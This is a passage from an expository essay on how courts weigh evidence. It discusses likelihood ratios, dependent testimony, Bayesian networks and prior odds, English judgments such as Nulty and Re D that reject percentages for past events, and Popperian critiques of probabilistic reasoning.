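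Between these extremes, suppose there is a 50% chance that the second bystander is only repeating the first. Given the first bystander's testimony, the probability that the second also blames the van is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the claim is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it is false. The second bystander's ratio is therefore about 1.7, and the pair's combined ratio is about 15.5. Even a 10% chance of copying lowers the combined ratio from 81 to about 43.

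The general rule covers all these cases:

ratio for both items = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

In *People v. Collins* (1968), witnesses to a robbery had described a couple with several unusual features. The prosecutor had a mathematician multiply assumed frequencies for these features, including one for beards and another for moustaches, as if the features were independent. The product was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a man with a beard may well be more likely than other men to have a moustache, and that the frequencies themselves had no reliable basis.

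Peirce noticed a similar problem with his own rule. Suppose someone hides a bean from a large bag, then repeatedly draws another bean and puts it back. Twenty black draws in a row are strong evidence that the hidden bean is black. After 1,010 black draws and 990 white ones, the chance that it is black is about even, although black is again twenty ahead. Peirce took this as an objection to balancing reasons. However, the draws are not independent in the sense his rule requires, because each one gives information about the bag's mixture and so about the next draw. If every mixture was equally probable at the start (an assumption Peirce rejected), Bayes' theorem gives odds of 21 to 1 in the first case and 1,011 to 991 in the second.

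Pieces of evidence can also count for more together than separately. *The Mathematics of Questions* (O'Flanagan, 2025) gives the example of a whole number between 1 and 100. If we learn that the number is even, the odds that it is 2 roughly double, and if we learn that it is prime, they roughly quadruple. If we learn both, we can be certain that it is 2.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of such connections. Each point stands for a proposition, and each arrow shows that one proposition directly affects the probability of another. Each point has a table giving the probability that its proposition is true for every combination of truth values of the propositions with arrows leading to it.

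In the cyclist's case, arrows run from "the van hit her" to each bystander's testimony. Two more arrows run to the second bystander's testimony, one from the first bystander's testimony and one from another point, "the second bystander is copying". A computer can then work out the effect of any new information. For example, a text message proving that the bystanders had agreed on a story would reduce their combined ratio from 15.5 to 9, even though the message by itself is not evidence of which van hit the cyclist.

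Lawyers and statisticians have modelled whole cases in this way. An English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons after an expert testified that the chance of two natural cot deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the figure for one death, which is valid only if nothing in a family's genes or home makes a second death more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a network by Norman Fenton and Martin Neil that links the causes of the two deaths. The evidence at trial raises the network's probability of guilt from about 8% to 70%. Adding the later discovery that the first son had a disease reduces it to less than 0.5%. An appeal court eventually overturned the conviction.

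A court can still calculate separate weights from such a network. The bruising on Clark's first son contributes about 6.8 decibans and the bruising on the second about 7.0. But these figures depend on the order in which the items enter the calculation. If one bystander is certainly copying the other, the testimony the court counts first has a ratio of 9 and the other has a ratio of 1. The total is the same either way, so the evidence as a whole has a definite weight even when its parts do not. The court can still use a scale, but it may have to weigh connected items together. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, therefore recommends assessing them jointly or in groups.

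### Where should the scale start?

Uneven prior odds put a weight in one party's pan before anyone testifies. Lazic suggests that even odds may often be appropriate, and that general statistics about similar events can enter as evidence if they are relevant and admissible. The result then depends only on the evidence the court hears, which seems fair to both sides.

Starting from even odds still makes an assumption about the facts, though. Suppose three vans were on the road and the cyclist sued each driver separately. If every case started from even odds, the three starting probabilities would add to 150%, although only one van hit her. Lazic avoids this by comparing the claimant's explanation with the specific explanation that the defence offers, not with every way the claim could be false. But odds between two explanations do not give the probability that the claim is true, which the threshold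 reading requires.

The court could also start from a population. If the town has 50 such vans, the prior odds are 1 to 49, which puts about 17 decibans in the defendant's pan. With the cyclist's three items added, her claim is still only 11% likely. If the court counts just the three vans on the road, the prior odds are 1 to 2 and the same items make her claim 75% likely. Good raises the same difficulty for a criminal trial, where the accused's initial probability of guilt is much smaller if he is treated as a random person in the world than if he is known to live in the village where the crime took place.

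In principle, the choice of population need not matter. A court that starts with 50 vans can treat the fact that only three were on the road as evidence, and will reach the same answer as one that starts with three. It can go wrong by leaving that fact out or counting it twice. Starting from the proportion of similar claims that turn out to be true is harder to defend as fair, because a claimant's prospects then depend on how honest other claimants were.

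Sometimes the court does not need an exact starting probability. The cyclist's evidence multiplies the odds by 6, so she wins if the starting probability was above one in seven. In *State v. Boyd* (1983), a genetic expert's figures implied that a man who was not a child's father had a 1 in 1,121 chance of matching. Such a match raises a starting probability of 1% to 92%, and any starting probability above about 0.1% is enough to meet the preponderance standard. Evidence this strong makes disputes about the starting probability unimportant. The cyclist's evidence is much weaker, so a judge who put the starting probability between 5% and 30% could not decide her case by this method.

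### Numbers without frequencies

Turing's team could learn from earlier messages how often various patterns occurred. A court can similarly use the frequency of a blood type, but it has no table showing how often this bystander, in this light, mistakes one van for another. Experiments on eyewitnesses provide averages, which the court must adjust to the circumstances using common sense.

According to Good, people could often judge a likelihood ratio without judging the two probabilities in it. The probability that a witness would use exactly the words she did is tiny whether or not her story is true, but a listener may still feel that her testimony is several times more probable if the story is true. Good recommended dividing the evidence in different ways and checking that the answers agree. For example, a juror could estimate the odds on all the evidence, then estimate the odds without the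 bystander's evidence and multiply them by the likelihood ratio for that evidence. If the two results differ, at least one of the judgements needs revising.

The weights need not be exact. Good (2003), in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, proposes representing an uncertain weight by a bell curve. Suppose each of the cyclist's three weights has a standard deviation of 2 decibans. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 3.5. The range within one standard deviation of the total then runs from odds of 2.7 to 1 up to 13 to 1, and she wins at both ends. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because a juror who trusts witnesses too much will probably overrate all of them.

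Putting a number on evidence can also hide confusion about what the number measures. In 2007, Barry George appealed against his conviction for murdering the television presenter Jill Dando. The court relied on an expert's estimate that the probability of finding a particle of gunshot residue in George's pocket was 1 in 100 whether or not he had fired the gun. That gives a ratio of 1, and George won the appeal. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a later study of the trial transcript found the expert had shifted between different pairs of hypotheses, which made the ratio meaningless.

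Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two critics of legal probabilism, worry that such probabilities are subjective and arbitrary, constrained only by the mathematical rules. Good's checks do not fully resolve this worry, because two jurors can both be consistent while one gives the bystander a ratio of 9 and the other gives her 2.

### Cox's theorem

Why should judgements about evidence obey the rules of probability in the first place? The physicist Richard Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, developed an answer that he had first published in 1946. He did not begin with probabilities. He supposed only that a number represents how credible a proposition is in the light of some information, and placed two main requirements on such numbers:

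- The credibility of "not A" depends only on the credibility of A.
- The credibility of "A and B" depends only on the credibility of A and the credibility of B supposing that A is true.

For example, how credible it is that the van hit the cyclist and that its driver was careless must depend on how credible it is that the van hit her, and how credible it is that the driver was careless if the van did hit her.

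The proof considers three propositions, A, B and C. Combining A with B and then adding C must give the same number as combining B with C first and then adding A. If the rule for combining is also smooth enough, it has to be multiplication, once the numbers are suitably relabeled. With some further conditions, the rule for "not A" becomes subtraction from 1. The numbers are then probabilities, or values on a scale such as decibans that can be converted into probabilities, and Bayes' theorem follows. Lazic applies this to trials, where it should not matter whether a court considers motive or opportunity first.

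The easiest requirement to reject is that a single real number measures credibility. Lazic treats this as a convenient representation, but Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, calls it a strong assumption because it means that any two beliefs are comparable. A judge may be unable to say whether a forgery in one case is more credible than a broken promise in another, less credible, or equally credible. Rival theories usually depart from Cox on this requirement, according to Bayesium's *probability theory does not extend logic*. Dempster–Shafer theory, for instance, uses a pair of numbers, so support for a claim and support for its denial can both be low when the evidence is poor. Glenn Shafer, one of its founders, also rejects Cox's rules for "not A" and "A and B".

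A critic might instead hold that a case is only as strong as its weakest part. If two elements of a claim each have a strength of 0.6, the whole claim is then also 0.6, not 0.36. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade showed in 1990 that a rule of this kind can satisfy both of Cox's main requirements without being equivalent to probability. To exclude it, the theorem needs a further condition, such as that strengthening either part always strengthens the whole. That condition is reasonable, because under the weakest-part rule, raising the second element from 0.6 to 0.99 would not help the claimant.

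Cox's argument also has a mathematical gap. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, Halpern (2011) constructed a system with finitely many possibilities that meets Cox's main requirements and has a smooth, increasing rule for combining credibility values, but does not reduce to probability. Different routes can agree for the few credibility values that occur in a small system without agreeing for all values. One standard repair assumes that the available values come arbitrarily close to every combination of numbers between 0 and 1, which is impossible in a finite system. Another adds irrelevant propositions, such as the results of endless coin tosses, to supply the missing values. Halpern considers the assumptions behind all these repairs rather strong. They also rule out the view that evidence comes in only a few grades, such as weak, moderate and strong.

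Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, gives a different proof that does not assume that credibilities are real numbers, or even that they can all be compared. He requires, among other things, that logically equivalent statements receive equal credibility and that irrelevant information changes nothing. He proves that credibility must then match the proportion of logically possible cases, among those the premises allow, in which the proposition is true. With no premises, "the defendant's van hit the cyclist" has a probability of one half. If we add the premise that exactly one of three vans, including the defendant's, hit her, the probability falls to one third. This proof answers the objection about single numbers, but to apply it a court must express everything it knows as definite premises, and Van Horn leaves open whether people can always do that.

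## Can a court give a probability to something that has already happened?

Saying there is an 86% probability that a van hit a cyclist assigns a probability to a past event. The English Court of Appeal has twice criticised this kind of reasoning, and Leggatt has since argued that the court's main reason for doing so was mistaken.

### The fire at the recycling centre

In April 2005 a fire broke out at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes. The council that owned it blamed Michael Nulty, an electrical engineer who had been working there alone, and claimed £2 million. The trial judge considered three possible causes: a cigarette end that Nulty had dropped, a spark from a disused cable that was still live, and arson. He ruled out arson. He thought it unlikely that an experienced electrician and former part-time fireman would drop a cigarette among waste paper, but he thought a spark from the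 cable was much less likely. He therefore concluded that the cigarette was "in law" the probable cause.

Nulty's insurer appealed. The council's barrister argued that the balance of probabilities means more than 50%, so a court with a closed list of possible causes should give each one a probability and check whether any exceeds that threshold. Lord Justice Toulson (2013), in *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council*, rejected this as "intrinsically unsound". He wrote that a future event can have a percentage chance, but nobody should say there is a 25% chance that a past event occurred, because "either it has or it has not". He called percentages for past events "illusory" and warned of "pseudo-mathematics".

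*McGregor on Damages* (2009) quotes a judge who said of past events that "There is no question of chance or probability", and then described the civil standard as a balance of probabilities.

Toulson still upheld the finding against Nulty. For the cable to have started the fire, a rat would have had to gnaw through hard plastic insulation, and somebody would have had to move the bare section against metal while the power was off. The cable would then have had to stay live for over half an hour after sparking. The main objection to the cigarette theory was that such carelessness would have been out of character. Toulson disagreed with the trial judge's legal reasoning only about the words "in law". No rule of law makes the most likely of the suggested causes the probable one, and a court must still ask whether that explanation is more likely than not to be true.

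A numerical example supports both the finding and the caution. Suppose the chance of a cigarette starting such a fire that afternoon was 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the cable doing so 1 in 20,000. Both were improbable beforehand, but there was a fire. If nothing else could have caused it, the odds are 20 to 1 that the cigarette did, a probability of about 95%. If causes that nobody had thought of had a combined chance of 1 in 1,000 of starting such a fire, the probability that the cigarette caused it falls to about 49%.

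### A covered die

Leggatt's example of two hidden coins refutes Toulson's general claim, because the probability that both are heads is 25% even though they have already landed. *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding* (Hunt and Mostyn, 2019) gives a similar example. Somebody rolls a five and covers the die before looking at it. The result is settled, but the person should still think the probability of a five is one in six.

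Ian Hunt is a statistician, and Nicholas Mostyn was a High Court judge. The Court of Appeal had criticised Mostyn's use of probability, and he and Hunt admit that their article is partly a vindication. They treat probability as a judge's degree of belief, while Leggatt means evidential probability. The coins and the die count against Toulson on either view. Leggatt thinks Toulson had physical chance in mind.

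Uncertainty about the future is often partly ignorance of the past. Understanding Uncertainty's *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)* uses the example of the athlete Oscar Pistorius, who then faced a murder charge. The odds of his conviction reflected both real unpredictability and ignorance of the facts, while whether he had knowingly shot his girlfriend was a matter of ignorance alone. It would be strange to allow a probability for the verdict but not for the facts it partly depended on.

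Toulson cited *Hotson*, the case of the boy with the injured hip, but he went further than that decision does. The Lords refused damages for the boy's lost 25% chance and so laid down a rule about compensation. That rule does not imply that the 25% was meaningless.

### The oxygen tap

In *Re D (a Child)*, Mostyn (2014) had to decide whether a mother had tried to kill her baby, who had spent her whole life in hospital and needed a constant supply of oxygen. One morning the baby's blood oxygen level fell, and a nurse who reached for the oxygen tap concluded that it was off. The parties agreed on three possible explanations. The nurse might have been mistaken, since the baby's oxygen level sometimes fell even when the supply was on. A student nurse might have turned the tap off by accident while checking the equipment. Or the mother might have turned it off deliberately.

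The local authority's barrister asked Mostyn to decide first whether the tap had been off, and only then who was responsible. Mostyn answered with an example. Suppose there is a 55% probability that somebody turned off the tap. If somebody did, there is a 60% probability that it was the student nurse and a 40% probability that it was the mother. The probability that the student nurse turned it off is then 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, and the probability for the mother is 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22.

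| Possibility | Probability | Probability if the court first treats the tap as certainly off |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody turned off the tap | 45% | 0% |
| The student nurse did, by accident | 33% | 60% |
| The mother did, deliberately | 22% | 40% |

A court that decided the questions one at a time would find that the student nurse had turned off the tap, although the probability that she had was 33%. If the figures for the two women were reversed, the court would find that the mother had tried to kill her child, again on a probability of 33%.

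The problem comes from treating each finding as certain before moving on to the next. In *Re B*, Lord Hoffmann described legal fact-finding as a "binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". A court needs some such rule at the end of a case, because it has to make an order or refuse one. If it applies the rule before then, it discards doubt that is still relevant, which is one way the conjunction problem can arise. Mostyn therefore recommended judging "in parallel, rather than in series", and Hunt and Mostyn would apply the binary rule only to the final probabilities.

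Deciding the questions in order can also waste evidence. Mostyn thought it would have been an extraordinary coincidence for the mother to tamper with the device just before the student nurse arrived to check it. The timing makes it less likely that the mother turned off the tap, and so somewhat less likely that anybody did. A court that has already decided that the tap was off cannot use the timing as evidence against that finding.

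Mostyn found, "on the barest balance of probabilities", that the tap had been off, but he also found that the evidence did not prove that either the mother or the student nurse had turned it off. He put no percentage on his finding about the mother, because Baroness Hale had called such figures "positively unhelpful" in *Re B*. His findings are consistent as statements of probability, but they are awkward under Hoffmann's rule, because the court must treat the tap as off while treating each of the only two people who could have turned it off as not having done so. Hunt and Mostyn later suggested that the rule need not have applied to the tap. That seems right, since the case depended on the allegation against the mother.

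### Three explanations for a death

In 2017 another High Court judge, Mr Justice Francis, reasoned similarly about the death of a ten-year-old girl. Her family had found her strangled, apparently by netting around her bunk bed. He put the probability of suicide at about 10%, and the probabilities of accident and deliberate killing at about 45% each. He added that nobody should regard these figures as accurate. Since suicide and accident together came to more than 50%, he held that the local authority had not proved its case, and he refused care orders for the five surviving children.

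The Court of Appeal set his order aside and sent the case back for a new hearing. Lady Justice King (2018), in *A (Children)*, rejected both assigning percentages and adding them up, and called the approach "pseudo-mathematical". Following Toulson, she held that a court should ask whether the case for believing an allegation is more compelling than the case for not believing it.

She also had a better reason for allowing the appeal. The girl had other injuries, and the medical experts agreed that these made a deliberate killing more likely, partly because an innocent explanation would have required two separate accidents. The judge's addition was correct, but he had given this important evidence no weight. Suppose the injuries were five times as probable if somebody killed the girl as if nobody did. Odds of 45 to 55 would then become 225 to 55, a probability of about 80%. King herself wrote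 that a court must consider the possibilities "both individually and together", which is hard to do without adding them up somehow.

Hunt and Mostyn regard the ruling as a serious restriction on judges, who may still reason about probabilities privately but may not say in a judgment that they relied on them. They call the role of probability theory "therapeutic", because a simple calculation can expose a contradiction. For example, a judge who thinks that each of three rival explanations is less than 50% likely cannot consistently find that any of them is more likely than not. They do not claim that probability theory is necessary or sufficient for good fact-finding.

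### What would a percentage measure?

Leggatt thinks Mostyn's reasoning about the tap was sound, but he agrees with Toulson that percentages for past events are usually misleading. A figure of 55% looks scientific, but "no system of measurement" could show that the evidence supports a claim to that degree. The figure mostly reflects how confident the judge feels. Leggatt accepts numbers as illustrations, which is how Mostyn used them, but would still rather judges avoided them.

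*In Defence of Subjectivity* (2026), a comment in a journal on legal evidence, describes subjective probability more favourably, as a "transparent quantification of a decision-maker's state of knowledge". A judge who writes "55%" tells the parties more about how close the case was than one who writes "on the balance of probabilities". But the figure measures only what the judge thinks, and Leggatt objects that nothing shows the evidence justifies 55% rather than 50% or 60%.

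False precision does more harm in some cases than in others. In *Re D*, suppose the probability that somebody turned off the tap was between 50% and 60%, and the probability that the student nurse did it, if somebody did, was between 50% and 70%. The probability that she turned it off is then between 25% and 42%, so the local authority's method would have given the wrong answer throughout the range. In the case of the girl's death, the result depended on the difference between 45% and just over 50%, and nobody could measure the strength of the evidence that precisely.

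Courts use figures more readily when researchers have counted something. In *Scientifically uncertain*, the barrister Ruck Keene (2026) describes the High Court case *Alexander v HCA International Ltd* (2026). A consultant had failed to prescribe the drug diclofenac for a procedure to remove a bile duct stone, and the patient developed severe pancreatitis. The court had to decide whether the drug would probably have prevented it.

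The experts agreed to use the relative risk, which is the rate of illness among patients who receive the drug divided by the rate among those who do not. If 10 in every 100 untreated patients fall ill but only 4 in every 100 treated patients do, the relative risk is 0.4. If the drug makes nobody ill, treatment would have prevented six of the ten illnesses in the untreated group. The probability that it would have prevented any one patient's illness is therefore 60%, if we know nothing else about that patient. By the same reasoning, a relative risk below 0.5 gives a probability above one half. The judge found that the relative risk was below 0.5 in the studies closest to the patient's circumstances, and the patient won. The judge rejected an expert's argument that only a 95% confidence level could satisfy the balance of probabilities, saying that the court was not looking for scientific certainty.

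In another clinical negligence case that year, *LXLP*, Mr Justice Kimblin called risk ratios "a tool and not an answer", because they describe other patients and cannot show whether the claimant would have followed the trend. Both cases concerned what would have happened with different treatment, so they do not contradict Toulson's remarks about events that did or did not occur.

### Is it enough to rank the possibilities?

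Leggatt thinks judges can often tell that one account is more probable than another, or much more probable, even when they cannot give either a number. According to *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation*, probability in law comes in degrees whether it is "cardinal or ordinal" (has numerical values or only an order), and a plaintiff's case must be more probable than its negation. That comparison requires only an order, so a judge who thinks the van more likely than not hit the cyclist can apply the preponderance standard without any figures. A threshold of 0.9 would be harder to apply without figures, because the judge would have to decide whether the claim was at least nine times as probable as its denial.

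However, ranking the separate explanations doesn't show whether the most likely one is more likely than not. Suppose a judge considers a deliberate killing the most likely explanation of a death, followed by an accident and then suicide. That ranking fits probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10%, which make a killing more likely than not, but it also fits 48%, 40% and 12%, which don't.

Ranking at each step has the same weakness. A judge might think that somebody probably turned off the tap and that, if so, it was probably the student nurse. With Mostyn's figures, the probability that she did it is 33%, but if the two steps were 90% and 80% probable, it would be 72%. The judge has to compare the allegation with all the alternatives combined. Mostyn also made this point without numbers when he said that a judge deciding who did a harmful act must allow for the possibility that nobody did it. Hunt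 and Mostyn, who accept that some probabilities can only be vague or comparative, suggest comparing the claim that the mother turned off the tap with the claim that either the student nurse did or nobody did.

Toulson's test could work in the same way, but its wording leaves this unclear. He distinguished failing to believe that something happened from believing that it did not, and he wrote of the case for "remaining agnostic". A judge who thinks a claim is 55% likely may well feel that the evidence favours staying agnostic, and the claim would then fail Toulson's test even though it was more likely than not. Hunt and Mostyn object that the Court of Appeal never explained what makes one case "more compelling" than another. But Toulson also wrote that the ultimate question is whether an explanation is more likely than not to be true, so he probably did not intend a stricter standard.

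Ranking can also produce rough probabilities. A judge who thinks a claim is more probable than a win for someone holding 54 tickets in a fair 100-ticket lottery, but less probable than a win for someone holding 56, has in effect given it a probability of about 55%. Few judges could make such fine comparisons, but many could say that a claim is more probable than a coin landing heads and less probable than a win for someone holding 90 tickets. If a judge cannot say whether the claim is more probable than heads, the judge has to decide the case on the burden of proof, as happened with the employee in *Morris*.

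## Do arguments have weights, or do they only succeed or fail?

Judges who refuse to use percentages still treat some evidence as stronger than other evidence. A few followers of the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) reject even that distinction. They hold that an argument either refutes a claim or leaves it standing, so a court has nothing to weigh. Popper himself accepted that scientists can test one theory more severely than another, but he denied that passing tests makes a theory probable.

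### Well tested is not the same as probable

Popper's first reason is that observations can refute a universal statement but can't establish it. A single white raven refutes "all ravens are black", but even after a million black ravens, the next one could be white. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought scientists should therefore make risky predictions and try to refute their theories. He called a theory "corroborated" if it had survived severe tests, which describes its record so far, not its chance of being true. Scientists may keep such a theory until it fails or a better one replaces it.

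Popper's second reason is that a bolder theory is less probable. "A cigarette started the fire" is more probable than "a cigarette that Nulty dropped started the fire", because the second statement can be true only if the first is. Scientists want bold theories, which explain more and are easier to test, so he concluded that "we do not aim at high probability". In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) regard this as one of the less controversial objections to probabilistic accounts of science. The objection matters little in a trial. The council that blamed Nulty needed the more specific claim because only that claim made him liable, but the court still wanted to know whether it was true.

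Popper also believed that a universal law has a prior probability of zero, as *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) explains. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could make such a law more probable. But trials mostly concern particular events, and a court does not start by assuming that a certain van could not have hit a certain cyclist.

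Another of his arguments compares two theories that fit the same evidence. In an example Martin and colleagues adapt from him, every observation of swans takes place in Raleigh, North Carolina, and every swan there is white. One theory is that all swans are white, and the other is that swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. Both theories predict every observation, so the odds between them never change, however many swans people see. Popper called this result "shattering", and *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) uses it to argue that probability theory cannot explain how people learn general laws.

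Under Bayes' theorem, these observations have a likelihood ratio of 1. The obvious remedy is to look at swans somewhere else. Until someone does, any preference between the theories has to come from the prior odds, and a defender of probability has to explain where those come from. Courts face a milder version of this problem when they choose their prior odds.

*Problems with Popper* (2012), which criticises Popper's grasp of probability, says he also thought it "clearly self-contradictory" that evidence could support a claim that remained less probable than its denial. The blood on the shopkeeper's window gave this kind of support, because the match multiplied the odds by 20 but left the probability at about 17%. This is not contradictory, because the log-weight measures how far the evidence moves the odds and the probability describes where they end up, and a single number cannot do both.

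### The Popper–Miller argument

Popper and Miller (1983) made a more technical argument in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*. They accepted that evidence E can raise the probability of a hypothesis H, but argued that the rise is never inductive, because E never supports anything beyond what it logically implies.

They split the hypothesis into two parts:

H = (H or E) and (H or not-E)

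The two sides are equivalent. If H is true, both parts are true. If H is false, both parts could be true only if E were true and false at once.

Learning E makes the first part certain, by pure logic. Popper and Miller concluded that any inductive support must show up in the second part. Once we know E, "H or not-E" is true exactly when H is, so its probability is Pr(H | E). Beforehand it was false only if E was true and H was false, so its probability was 1 − Pr(E) × (1 − Pr(H | E)). Subtracting the earlier probability from the later one gives the change:

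change in (H or not-E) = −(1 − Pr(E)) × (1 − Pr(H | E))

Neither bracket can be negative, so E never raises the probability of the second part, and E lowers that probability unless E was already certain or makes H certain. The probability of the first part rises by 1 − Pr(H or E), and the two changes add up to the total change in the probability of H.

The example of the cyclist and the bystander illustrates this. Let H be "the van hit her" and E be "the bystander says the van hit her". With even starting odds and the earlier likelihood ratio of 9, the probabilities are as follows.

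| Statement | Before the testimony | After it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| H or E | 55% | 100% | +45 |
| H or not-E | 95% | 90% | −5 |
| H | 50% | 90% | +40 |

Popper and Miller called their result "completely devastating" to the idea that probability theory describes induction. Most philosophers were not persuaded. The standard reply is that the algebra is correct, but "H or not-E" is not the part of H's content that goes beyond E.

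Popper and Miller chose "H or not-E" because it is the least you have to add to E to get H. But some of what H says follows from neither E nor "H or not-E" alone, only from the two together. H itself is the simplest example. "The van hit her" (H) goes beyond "the bystander says it did" (E), and the testimony raised the probability of H from 50% to 90%.

Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* gives an example from geometry. Let H be Euclid's geometry, and let E be the discovery that one of its axioms, the parallel postulate, is false. "H or not-E" is then equivalent to the parallel postulate. Pythagoras' theorem is part of the content of Euclid's geometry that goes beyond E, but it does not follow from the parallel postulate alone.

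In 1987 Popper and Miller conceded the facts in such examples, but replied that their critics had not found a case in which evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis without any deductive connection between the two. That is true, but as Intellectual Mathematics points out, it is a different claim and follows immediately from the formulas. Popper and Miller also said that finding a better definition of the content of H that goes beyond E was a problem for people who believe in induction. This reply is weak because their own proof depends on having the right definition.

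Even if Popper and Miller were right, the outcome of the cyclist's case would be the same. The court needs to know whether her claim is more likely than not, given the testimony. Its probability is 90%, whether we call the 40-point rise deductive or inductive.

### Deutsch's objection

In *Simple refutation of the 'Bayesian' philosophy of science*, the physicist David Deutsch, another follower of Popper, argues that scientists seek theories with explanatory power, not high probability. His example is the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun. Suppose it has an amount q of whatever scientists value in a theory. If q were a probability, the theory's denial would have 1 − q. But "nuclear fusion does not power the sun" explains nothing, so it should have none of what scientists value. Deutsch adds that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true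 is zero, yet having both is much better than having neither.

This is a good argument about what makes a theory valuable, but a court has a narrower task. The denial of a claim matters in court even if it explains nothing. If the van driver proves that his van was in a garage all day, he wins without explaining who hit the cyclist.

Deutsch also accepts some uses of probability. He told the interviewer Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that he has "no quarrel" with using conditional probabilities correctly, for example to work out how surprising it is that your milkman was born in your village. He accepts a probability when a good explanation of a physical process supports it, as with the chance of an impact from the asteroid belt. A court applying that test could probably use the frequency of a blood type, but not a percentage for the honesty of a particular witness.

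### Decisive and indecisive arguments

Elliot Temple, who developed a philosophy called Critical Fallibilism from Popper's work, rejects the idea that arguments have weights. In *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, Temple (2026) calls an argument decisive if nobody can consistently accept it and reject its conclusion. For example, "this raven is white" is a decisive argument against "all ravens are black".

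"This raven is black" is an indecisive argument for "All ravens are black." Someone can accept it and still believe there is a white raven somewhere, and a million more black ravens would not change that. Temple infers that indecisive arguments have no logical force, even when added together.

Popper argued that criticism is better than support. Temple thinks Popper missed a more basic distinction between decisive and indecisive arguments, although nearly all decisive arguments are criticisms. An aeroplane can have any number of good features and still crash because of one fault in the engine. To prove that it will fly safely, an engineer would have to rule out every possible fault.

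Temple also objects to adding up unlike merits. A house might have a swimming pool, a large garden and attractive paintwork. To give it a total score, the buyer has to convert all three into a common unit of goodness. Temple argues that such conversions are possible only in special cases and are usually rough. Physicists have an exact formula for converting mass into energy, but buyers have no such formula for converting a garden into a pool. The importance of a feature also changes with its amount, so a fourth bedroom may be essential to a family that would hardly use a ninth.

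Temple's alternative is to judge an idea only in relation to a purpose and a context. Buying a burger at McDonald's succeeds if the purpose is to get lunch, but fails if it is to get a gluten-free lunch. An indecisive argument can then become a decisive one in two steps:

1. Turn the merit of one option into a fault of its rivals. "McDonald's is close" becomes "Burger King is too far away".
2. Make the purpose precise enough to separate success from failure. If the purpose is to eat somewhere within five minutes' walk, a restaurant ten minutes away fails.

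The person then has to check whether the new criticism is true. If Burger King is just as close, the original argument was a bad reason for preferring McDonald's. Temple conjectures that an argument is mistaken if nobody can convert it in this way.

Quantities still matter in this method, but only at what Temple calls breakpoints, where a difference in amount determines success or failure. For example, a $100 price is a decisive objection for a buyer with $20 but no objection for one with $200.

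The preponderance standard is itself a breakpoint, because the law requires a claim to be more than 50% likely. "The evidence makes this claim only 40% likely" is therefore a decisive criticism of a verdict for the claimant. A court can weigh the evidence first and still reach a yes-or-no verdict, so Temple's position challenges the scale only if courts can reach their verdicts without weighing the evidence.

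### Do likelihood ratios supply a common unit?

Rosenbaum (2020), a member of Temple's online discussion group, complains in *What is the standard view about how to judge ideas?* that nobody has ever explained how to tell whether an inconclusive argument favours an idea. Likelihood ratios give a direct answer, because evidence with a ratio above 1 favours the claim.

They also provide a common unit. A reader debating Temple in the comments on the essay argued that people who weigh apples against oranges first convert both into value. Temple replied that this conversion is the difficulty. Temple has a point about house-buying, since a family may have no settled view of how many square metres of garden a pool is worth.

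Evidence about a single disputed fact is different. The bystander's testimony, the silent sensor and the scrape on the van are very different things, but each is more or less probable depending on whether the van hit the cyclist. The court can therefore convert all three into likelihood ratios without deciding how valuable anything is. This seems to be one of Temple's special cases. (Susan Haack makes a separate objection, that the strength of evidence is not a probability.)

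Temple's better objection is about where the numbers come from. If people choose numbers because they feel about right, they might as well choose a conclusion that feels about right. And if they need intelligent judgement to choose good numbers, weighing cannot be the basic way people think.

Good's consistency checks are an answer to the first point, because they can expose a mistake that would go unnoticed in a verdict based on feeling alone. The second point may be right, but it matters less in court, where a judge wants a method that helps people who can already think rather than a complete theory of thinking.

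### Which side of a contradiction is false?

If someone reports a white raven, either some ravens are not black or the observer has made an error, and we cannot tell which by logic alone. Temple's critic gave two examples of mistaken observations, the canals that astronomers once thought they saw on Mars and the supposed discovery of cold fusion. The critic argued that because a contradiction counts equally against the general claim and the observation, people have to weigh the two to decide which to give up.

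Temple answered that a decisive argument can still be mistaken. It settles the matter if its premises and the background knowledge are true, but people can later revise either. A million black ravens would not settle whether all ravens are black, even if every observation were correct. Temple also said that choosing the side with more weight is only one way to resolve a contradiction, but did not describe another in that exchange.

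In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2015) accepts that no experimental result contradicts a theory by itself, since the equipment may be faulty. He treats a surprising result as a problem for scientists to explain, and argues that they should reject the theory only if they have a good rival explanation that covers both the new result and the old ones. For example, physicists once measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light, which relativity forbids. Nobody found a good explanation involving new laws of physics, but a badly attached optical cable accounted for the result. On this account, the physicists did not have to weigh relativity against the measurement.

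Searching for the source of a conflict in the evidence works well when somebody finds it. Scientists can leave the problem open for years until then, but a court has to give judgment at the end of the trial, even if nobody has discovered why two honest-looking witnesses disagree.

Popper held that every test of a theory ends with a report of some particular fact, which scientists agree to accept for the time being. He compared this to a jury's verdict, in which the jurors follow set procedures and agree to accept a statement about what happened. The statement may still be false, which is why the law allows courts to quash verdicts. Popper thought experience can prompt people to accept a report, but cannot justify it any more than "thumping the table" can.

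This comparison gives jurors little guidance. Scientists can use a reported fact to refute a theory once they have accepted the report, but jurors have to decide whether to accept the report in the first place. Popper was describing the status of a verdict, not proposing a standard of proof.

### Two witnesses to a contract
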